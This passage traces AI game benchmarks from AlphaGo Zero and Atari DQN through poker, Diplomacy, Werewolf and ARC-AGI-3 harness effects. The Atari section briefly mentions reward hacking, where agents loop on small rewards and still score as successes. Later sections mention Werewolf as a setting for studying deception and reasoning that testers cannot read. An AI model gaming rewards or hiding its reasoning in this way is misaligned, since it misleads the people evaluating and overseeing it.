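After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Search was still essential. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, below the program that beat Fan Hui.

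### One method for several games

Once no human player could test these programs, DeepMind's researchers began to emphasise how little knowledge they had built into them. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists everything they gave the program: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected.

AlphaZero didn't use the rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained it separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost the same settings for each (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017), a review of the results. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but used 5,000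 of Google's specialised chips in that time just to generate games.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It returned to the selective search that Shannon had called "Type B", but used a trained network to guide the search much better than the old rules of thumb had. It also benefited from averaging over many positions, which lets errors partly cancel, whereas minimax can base its whole decision on one position that the network has badly misjudged.

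This result weakens the complaint that chess itself pushed researchers towards brute force. The rules were the same in 2017 as in 1975. Brute force had been the best way to win with the earlier computers and learning methods.

### What self-play needs

Silver and colleagues describe their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play as AlphaGo Zero used it depends on exact rules, a definite result and players with opposing goals.

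The program needs exact rules because its search explores thousands of moves it never plays, and it has to know what each would lead to. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) points out that the rules of Go and chess let a program plan many steps ahead accurately. If a program has to learn how its environment behaves, small errors add up with each step it plans.

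The program ultimately learns from the definite result of each game. Even in Go, DeepMind's researchers had to take some care to get one. Human players usually stop once the outcome is clear, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if play ends before the boundaries are settled. The researchers therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final board.

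Opposition matters in self-play because each copy of the program benefits from the other's mistakes. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and nobody has to design harder tests. Two copies of an email assistant writing to each other would not gain by exposing each other's errors, and their exchange would not reveal what the user wanted.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, relaxed some of these conditions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules used in the search with a network that predicts the consequences of imagined moves. The network converts what it observes into a list of numbers, updates the list for each imagined move, and uses it to predict the reward, the likely next move and the eventual result. The numbers do not have to describe a real board, as long as the predictions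 are accurate.

MuZero could look ahead without being given the rules, but it still got the legal moves in the current position from the real game and learned by playing huge numbers of real games. It could also learn without an opponent, in single-player Atari games that award points during play. In every case, it still relied on an exact score. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

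In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when the search ran up to 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers thought this might be because the learned model was less accurate there.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes those programs. His first two examples are chess and Go, followed by speech recognition and computer vision. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, he favours search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computing power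 grows. He concludes that researchers should stop modelling programs on how they believe their own minds work, and build in only general methods of discovery.

The best evidence from Go that human knowledge can hold a program back is AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network, learning method and search but added human games and hand-designed features. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who worked on Deep Blue, had noticed something similar by 1991. He told the chess panel that experts had repeatedly adjusted the evaluation function of his earlier machine, Deep Thought, without significantly improving it, and had sometimes made it worse.

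The history of chess fits Sutton's account less well. He writes that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding and were dismayed when search won in 1997, but tournament programmers had mostly switched to deep search two decades earlier. In 2016, Stockfish still combined fast search with features designed by grandmasters. Cheaper computing also does not explain all the progress in Go. In a comparison using the same training data, a newer network design added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's strength, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Researchers had to come up with these ideas, even though they are general enough to fit Sutton's advice.

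Extra computing power is also unusually useful in games. With twice as much, a Go program can play twice as many games and learn from twice as many definite results. An email assistant's developer cannot get twice as many reliable judgements from its user by doubling the computing power. Sutton's examples from speech and vision show that large-scale learning works without a perfect scorer, but those systems learned from data that people had collected. The argument for learning without any human examples depends much more on games.

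### From Go to mathematics and science

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, made the strongest case for games on the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) traces a series of scientific and mathematical systems back to AlphaGo. He had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but part of it had begun as a prediction. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) named protein folding as a "structured" problem to which similar techniques might apply, three years before DeepMind's breakthrough on it.

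The systems differ a good deal in how much they inherited from AlphaGo and in how anyone can tell whether their answers are right:

| System | Connection that Hassabis describes | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | AlphaZero's learning and search, combined with language models | Exactly, since a computer can check a formal proof |
| AlphaEvolve | Searches through computer code as AlphaGo searched through moves | Exactly for a new way to multiply matrices; by tests and measurements for many other programs |
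| AlphaFold 2 | AlphaGo showed that the technology was ready for science | Against structures measured in a laboratory |
| Gemini Deep Think | An approach "inspired by AlphaGo" | By expert graders, for proofs in ordinary language |
| AI co-scientist | AlphaGo's search and reasoning principles, with agents that debate hypotheses | By experiment |

AlphaProof is the clearest descendant of the Go programs, and Hassabis calls it the most direct. In formal mathematics, as in Go, the rules are exact, and a finished proof is either valid or not. AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve also fits the pattern well when a program's output can be tested exactly. Neither AlphaProof nor AlphaEvolve needs an opponent, so of the conditions for self-play, the exact checker seems to have been the most important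 to keep.

AlphaFold 2 is a weaker example of inheritance because it learned to predict protein shapes from structures scientists had already measured, without self-play. AlphaGo may have given DeepMind the confidence, staff and money to attempt the problem, which would be a real benefit of games even though they didn't supply the method. Hassabis does not explain what "inspired by" covers for Deep Think.

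Other evidence doesn't depend on DeepMind's later products. The AlphaGo Zero paper points out that researchers first introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go and temporal-difference learning, which corrects earlier estimates with later ones, for checkers. Very similar algorithms then proved useful in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. McCarthy's joke about racing fruit flies applies much less easily to this work than to Deep Blue, though nobody can know whether researchers would have found the same methods without games.

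The AI co-scientist is the furthest from a board game. In a test with Imperial College London, it drew on decades of literature to produce the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had spent years developing and confirming by experiment. The result was impressive, but the test was possible only because people had already done the laboratory work.

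## How did Atari games become a standard test suite?

In the early 2010s, some researchers wanted a test that required one learning method to handle many unrelated tasks and work out what was happening from pictures. Go did not meet these requirements, because a Go program receives the exact position of every stone and its designers can tailor it to that one game. The researchers chose video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

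### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that connects an AI agent to an emulated console. Every game uses the same interface. The agent receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The software passes any change in the game's own score to the agent as a reward and signals when the game is over. It can also save and restore a game, and run it at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed.

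Researchers who invent their own test problems may favour ones that suit their methods, so Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting, and made by somebody else. Atari's programmers had written the games to entertain people, and each game came with a score. (Safety researchers later removed the scores and trained Atari agents on people's preferences instead.) But nobody had designed the scores to measure intelligence. In Tennis and Double Dunk, the best result in the first experiments came from an agent that lost no points because it did not play.

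In one of those experiments, Bellemare and colleagues gave a learning agent the console's 128 bytes of working memory instead of the picture. This memory holds nearly the whole state of the game, so they were surprised that the agent did no better than those that saw the screen. The picture seems to arrange the information in a way that is easier to learn from.

"The Arcade Learning Environment" described the games as "clean, easily-emulated domains" that still posed many real-world difficulties. To keep the test fair, the researchers tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. Some later researchers, however, tuned their agents on the same games they used to report results.

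### The deep Q-network

In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon by training a neural network through self-play. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Learning with neural networks could also become unstable, so most of these researchers turned to simpler methods.

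Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revived the idea at DeepMind. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learns as follows:

1. **Prepare the picture.** The program turns the screen grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks it with the three screens before it.
2. **Value the actions.** The network takes the stack and gives a number, Q, for every available action. Q estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less.
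3. **Act.** The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random to discover something new. It repeats each action for four frames.
4. **Remember.** It stores what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it saw next, and keeps about a million such records.
5. **Learn.** It draws 32 records at random, and for each one moves the old estimate towards

r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

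Suppose the program breaks a brick in Breakout and gets a reward of 1, the highest Q in the next situation is 2.0, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the network had estimated 2.5, training raises that estimate slightly. The random draw in the last step is important because successive screens are almost identical. Without it, an agent that has been moving left for a while would learn only about the left side of the screen.

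In 2015 DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature* that used a second copy of the network to calculate the targets. The program updated this copy only once every 10,000 steps, so the targets stayed fixed between updates while the main network learned.

The stack of four screens gives the network information that a single screen lacks. One picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so Mnih and colleagues classed the task as partially observed. Four pictures, taken over about a fifth of a second, let the network detect the direction of motion. This makes many Atari games nearly fully observed. However, Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting the player's paddle in Pong exactly requires knowing the last 18 actions, and anything that left the screen a second ago is missing from the stack. Skipping frames could also hide information. The lasers in Space Invaders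 blink, and an agent that saw every fourth frame never saw them, so Mnih and colleagues had it look at every third frame instead.

They also changed the reward used in training. Because scores vary widely between games, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. The agent therefore couldn't tell a large gain from a small one, but they still judged it by the real score.

In 2013, DQN beat a human expert at three of seven games: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. At Q*bert it scored about a tenth as much as the expert. The 2015 study trained DQN on 49 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind used the same design and learning method for every game but trained a new network for each. Plaat notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

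Other researchers soon needed Atari results to compare their methods with anyone else's. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this as its reason for using the Atari environment, and adds that most reinforcement learning publications since the environment's release had used it too.

### Scoring against a person

A thousand points may be excellent in one game and dismal in another. To put the games on one scale, DeepMind used the human-normalised score:

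(agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. A result of 0% therefore matches random play, and 100% matches the tester. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) reprints the 2015 figures. The result is (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27, or 1,327%, for Breakout and (2,311 − 307.3) ÷ (15,693 − 307.3) = 0.13, or 13%, for Ms. Pac-Man.

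| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN's mean score over all 49 games is 241%, where 100% matches a human player, but a few very high results inflate it. Without the top three (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout), the mean falls to 136%. The median is 93.5%, and it would be the same if DQN had scored nothing in all 24 games below it. It therefore doesn't reflect how completely DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning a single point.

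DeepMind counted anything above 75% as human level, and DQN passed that mark in 29 games. It reached 100% in 23.

A very high percentage can also mean that the human did badly. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only 6% more than random button-pressing, so the formula divides by a small number. The problem is worse in Double Dunk. In one set of results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the human beat the random player by just 1.6 points, and the normalised scores of three similar agents range from −350% to 981%. The reference scores also differ between papers. Daley and Amato list the human score for Boxing as 4.3, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 12.1 and credits it to the same 2015 study. Using the higher score would cut DQN's Boxing result from 1,707% to about 600%.

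### Memorised games and lucky runs

The original console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick movements always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much an agent could gain from this, using a program called the Brute. The Brute records the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with an occasional random change. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

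Their remedy was "sticky actions", which give the console a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With this change, the Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, and DQN's hardly changed. So DQN had learned to respond to the screen, but the old test could not have distinguished it from a program that had memorized a sequence of actions.

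Sticky actions don't fix problems with the score itself. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop while ignoring what people would consider the point of the game. This reward hacking counts as success on the leaderboard.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues questioned whether many reported improvements were real. Training is partly random, so the same algorithm gets different scores each time. But five training runs on each of the 50 or so games took more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and since DQN most researchers had reported five runs or fewer.

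Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a smaller test, with 26 games and two to three hours of play per game. They found that median scores from a handful of runs varied widely, and that settling a comparison might take 50 to 100 runs. Some researchers had also reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its score at the end. One algorithm, CURL, appeared to beat another, DER, largely because of this difference. When Agarwal and colleagues judged DER by its best score too, it scored far higher than CURL.

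"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended reporting a range of plausible values and using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. For DQN's 49 scores in 2015, this mean is about 102%. Video Pinball and Boxing can't inflate it, but it also leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, so a mean that is good for comparing algorithms can still be a poor guide to where they fail.

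### All 57 games

By 2019 the best agents scored far above the human scores in most games but very poorly in a few. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tried to fix these failures in *Agent57*. They used a capped score, which counts anything above 100% of the human score as 100%, so an agent can't offset a very low score in one game by doing better than humans in another.

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
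|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human score | 57 of 57 | 51 of 57 |

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has the highest mean and median scores. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

The remaining games were hard because rewards were either rare or delayed. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of actions may come before the first point, so Agent57 adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but learns the result only at the bottom of the slope, so the agent has to give distant rewards almost full weight. That setting made learning unstable in other games. Agent57 therefore trains 32 styles of play that give different weights to novelty and distant rewards, and a simple controller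 learns which works best in each game.

Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of play at normal speed. Its reported results are the best averages it reached during training, a practice that Agarwal and colleagues criticised a year later. Agents soon needed fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that, after 200 million frames, scored more in Asterix than Agent57 had after 90 billion, though much less in Alien.

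Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the human scores may understate what people can do, and that even after passing those scores in every game, agents remained far from the best possible result in some. But researchers could no longer use human scores to rank the leading programs, as had already happened in chess and Othello.

### Was it ever a fair contest?

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no way of comparing people and machines at a game is completely fair. The two sides may differ in what they perceive, how fast and precisely they can act, how much they have practised, what they know beforehand, how much computing they use and what common sense they bring. Making them equal in one respect can leave them unequal in another.

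Atari has most of these problems, and they don't all favour the machine. The emulator waits while DQN chooses an action, so the agent has no reaction time. It also practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, whereas the expert in the 2013 study played for around two hours. But a person who sees a key and a locked door already has a good idea what to do. Bellemare and colleagues pointed out this advantage in 2012, and added that people often play without trying to get the highest score.

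The human score also depends on who is playing. In Seaquest, a beginner in Bellemare and colleagues' study averaged 156 points, while DeepMind reported human scores of 28,010 in 2013 and 20,182 in 2015. DQN's 5,286 points are about 34 times the beginner's score and about a quarter of the professional's 2015 score. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither supports a general claim that DQN plays better or worse than people. Comparing two programs under the same conditions is much more reliable, and most researchers used Atari for that purpose.

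### Atari with a real joystick

Bellemare and colleagues had suggested moving to newer consoles once Atari became too easy. Other researchers have since built new games for testing AI, such as ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules. At Keen Technologies, a company whose researchers include the programmer John Carmack and "The Bitter Lesson" author Rich Sutton, a team kept the Atari games but removed some of the emulator's conveniences.

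In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches a small screen through a camera and moves an ordinary Atari joystick with motors. The game keeps running while the robot responds. About 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames, pass between a signal on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to human reaction time, and it means the agent always sees a slightly outdated version of the game.

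The robot learned all six games in the experiment, with five and a half hours of practice each time. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in. Javed and colleagues then moved the trained agents to a second robot of the same design, where the agents did worse in every game. In Pong, they moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the researchers let agents keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, the agents' scores improved.

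An emulator would not have revealed this weakness, because every copy behaves identically. The goal is still as clearly defined as before, however, because Javed and colleagues display coded markers next to the game so that the camera can read each reward exactly.

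## Has AI also been measured on games with hidden information or unstated rules?

Researchers have also tested programs on games that hide important facts from the player. Chess, Othello and Go programs, by contrast, see the whole board, and an Atari agent sees most of what matters on its screen. The theory of hidden-information games is as old as computer chess. Harold Kuhn, an American mathematician, published a complete analysis of a tiny poker game in 1950, the year of Shannon's chess article. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group built the checkers champion Chinook, was working on full-size poker by the late 1990s.

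### Why hidden cards change good play

A poker player sees her own cards and every bet, but not her opponent's cards. Game theorists call a group of positions that look identical to the player who has to move an "information set". The poker player can't plan one move for when her opponent has a strong hand and another for when he has a weak one, because she doesn't know which position she is in.

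A program can solve noughts and crosses by working backwards because the value of a position depends only on what can still happen. In poker, the value of calling a bet also depends on how the opponent would have played every other hand he might hold.

Kuhn's game has two players and three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King:

1. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card.
2. The first player checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip.
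3. After a check, the second player can also check or bet one chip.
4. A player who faces a bet either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet.
5. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Folding therefore costs one chip. A comparison of cards is worth one chip if nobody bet and two if somebody did.

In the simplest optimal strategy, the first player always checks. Suppose the second player then bets only with the King. The first player can safely fold the Queen to every bet, so the King never wins an extra chip from it. If he also bets with every Jack, as a bluff, the Queen should always call, because it wins as often as it loses. The best frequency lies in between. If he bets with every King and a fraction b of his Jacks, calling with the Queen earns on average

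(2b − 2) ÷ (1 + b)

Folding earns −1, and calling earns the same when b = 1/3. At that frequency, the second player holds the King three out of four times he bets, and the first player gains nothing by calling more or less often. By a similar calculation, she should call with the Queen a third of the time, so that he gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

| First player | Second player | What happens after the first player checks | First player's average result |
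|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Second player checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | Second player bets, first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Second player bets, first calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, first always calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Second player checks | +1 |

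The six deals are equally likely and their results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. She can't do better against a perfect opponent. If he never bluffed, she could fold every Queen to a bet and break even on average. His advantage therefore depends on bluffing at random. A poker program that bet only with certain cards would reveal them, whereas a perfect chess program can always play the same move in the same position.

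### Regret matching

For larger games, programs can find such frequencies by regret matching, a rule the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. After each round, the program works out how much more it would have earned from each action it didn't take, and adds the difference to that action's "regret". It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals.

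Suppose a program holds the Queen and folds to a bluff. It loses one chip when calling would have won two, so calling gets a regret of 3. Next time it calls, but the opponent has the King. It loses two chips when folding would have lost one, so folding gets a regret of 1. The program will now call with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta extended the rule to games with many decisions. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a separate tally for every information set. When two copies play each other in a zero-sum game, the average of their past strategies approaches optimal play, although the latest strategy may keep fluctuating.

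### Poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used a form of this method in Libratus. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists and won about $1.77 million in chips. The organisers reset both players' chips to the same amount before every hand and dealt mirrored cards to pairs of professionals to reduce the effect of luck. Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a more detailed one for each situation as it arose.

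Their next program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at a time in 2019. It won by a clear margin across 10,000 hands, and the players again started each hand with equal chips. No theorem guarantees that this kind of self-play finds a winning strategy with more than two players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its results in these games.

The fast video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide whatever a player's own units cannot see. DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games against two StarCraft professionals in matches announced in January 2019. These games used one map and one of the three playable races, and AlphaStar could view all visible parts of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. A newer version that also had to move a camera lost an exhibition game. Later that year, DeepMind tested AlphaStar on an online ladder with all three races, a camera and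 limits on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of players.

OpenAI Five, a team of five Dota agents, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. Both sides had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual hundred or more, and the agents received data directly from the game instead of reading the screen. When OpenAI let the public play against them, the agents won over 99% of more than 7,000 games.

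In Diplomacy, seven players compete over a map that everyone can see, but they negotiate in private and submit their orders at the same time, so each has to guess what the others will do. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The games allowed only five minutes per turn, and the other players didn't know that one of them was a machine. Cicero needed people as allies, and a program that learned only from copies of itself could settle on conventions that people don't follow, so Meta's researchers tied its planning to records of human play.

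### Poker and Werewolf for language models

Each of these programs could play only one game. Google's Game Arena, a public platform launched in August 2025, instead tests general-purpose language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues for returning to games because models may have memorised the answers to fixed test questions, ratings by human judges are subjective, and a game gets harder as the opponents improve. The platform began with chess, and Google accepted that the older specialised chess programs would beat every language model.

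In February 2026 Google added two games with hidden information to Game Arena because, as Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." One was two-player no-limit hold'em, the poker game that Libratus had won nine years earlier. The other was Werewolf, in which "villagers" talk and vote to identify the "werewolves" hidden among them. Kelly also presents Werewolf as a way to study deception without real-world consequences, which safety researchers want to do too. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings at the time. The code that runs the games is public, so outsiders can check for unfair settings.

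### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, does not tell players the rules. Earlier versions were fixed puzzles with coloured grids, and the foundation suspected that models had trained on many similar ones. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Gemini 3, given a grid of numbers, reasoned using the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

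*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two solved every level at the first attempt.

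*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with a transition rule T, which determines how the state changes, and a function G, which determines whether a state counts as success. The agent knows neither and has to infer both from what it observes. DQN also began its Atari games without the rules, but it received points as it played and had weeks of practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the agent's first encounter with a game, so every experiment adds to the total.

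The score for a completed level is

(h ÷ a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among the people who completed it. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent gets 25%. With 100 actions it gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count. An agent can earn a little over 100% for an unusually short solution, up to a cap that stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

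Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the human figure on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21 = 54%

The benchmark score is the average over all games. As with Atari, the human reference is easy to misread. A score of 100% means matching a typical successful player on every level, and the reference for each level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

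### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A few weeks later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Its makers were puzzled by the low score because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI looked for the cause in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees, remembers and may do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and brief notes, and it dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, with less and less evidence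 of how the game had begun.

OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off, which removed whole sections of the record, with compaction. This summarising step loses details, and Summer Yue blamed it when her email agent forgot an instruction. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

The foundation had good reason to use a plain harness. A special harness can contain its designers' insights into particular games, and those insights would then count toward the model's score. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build special harnesses for three public games and then tried them on others. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the same model scored 0% with or without it.

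But OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article's headline comparison is 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5's appears to be an official result on hidden ones.

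In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records, at a cost of $18,817. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only the higher score.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
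|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% required the adapter. Other companies' models had also come close to 100% by then, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ARC Prize's *Results* lists at 99.09%.

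Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports, including one from her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two scores came from different harnesses. But her headline understates how much the model itself improved. Under the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter then added another 37 points without any change to the model.

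### Memory as part of the test

An ARC-AGI-3 player, unlike a noughts-and-crosses program, needs to remember what it has tried, because the current screen doesn't show what earlier experiments revealed about the rules. A harness that discards this information makes the game harder.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With the standard harness, more effort raised the score from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards, and Constantin reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for only some of the lost memory.

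The form of the memory matters too. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules it has inferred as a computer program. The harness checks the program against every past move, lets the model use it to plan, and stops a plan as soon as the real game departs from the program's prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in an ordinary coding harness, where it could already keep notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. On the ten hardest games, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, scored 72.9% when it wrote a program and 58.8% when it had to use prose notes instead. The foundation refuses to publish official scores for these public games because designers can study the games. But Schema also helped GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a separate set of text games with unstated rules. The model won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 without it.

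ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, and neither is definitive. The standard harness measures how well a model performs when it can pass only its own notes from one turn to the next. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model and to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their earlier reasoning. But it passes on the model's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls "opaque", so the people running the test can't read everything the model carries forward.

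### What these games keep clean

Hiding cards, maps or rules takes away one of the three kinds of cleanness, the player's view of the whole state. It leaves most of the other two in place:

| Setting | Agent sees the whole state | Goal is an exact score | Researcher can check claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | No, opponents' cards are hidden | Yes | The cards, but often not the best move |
| StarCraft II and Dota 2 | No, much of the map is hidden | Yes | The whole map, but not the best move |
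| Diplomacy with negotiation | The board, but not other players' private messages | Yes | Moves and messages, but not what people meant |
| Werewolf | No, roles are hidden | Yes | Every role and vote, but not every motive |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not always, and the rules are unstated | Yes, but the agent has to discover it | Yes, including the rules |

In all of these games, the designer can say exactly who won. The ARC-AGI-3 agent doesn't know its goal at first, but the goal is written in the game's code, so the software can check for success without human judgement. Researchers can also see information that was hidden from the players. They can turn over the cards after a hand of poker, or compare each claim with the speaker's role after a game of Werewolf.

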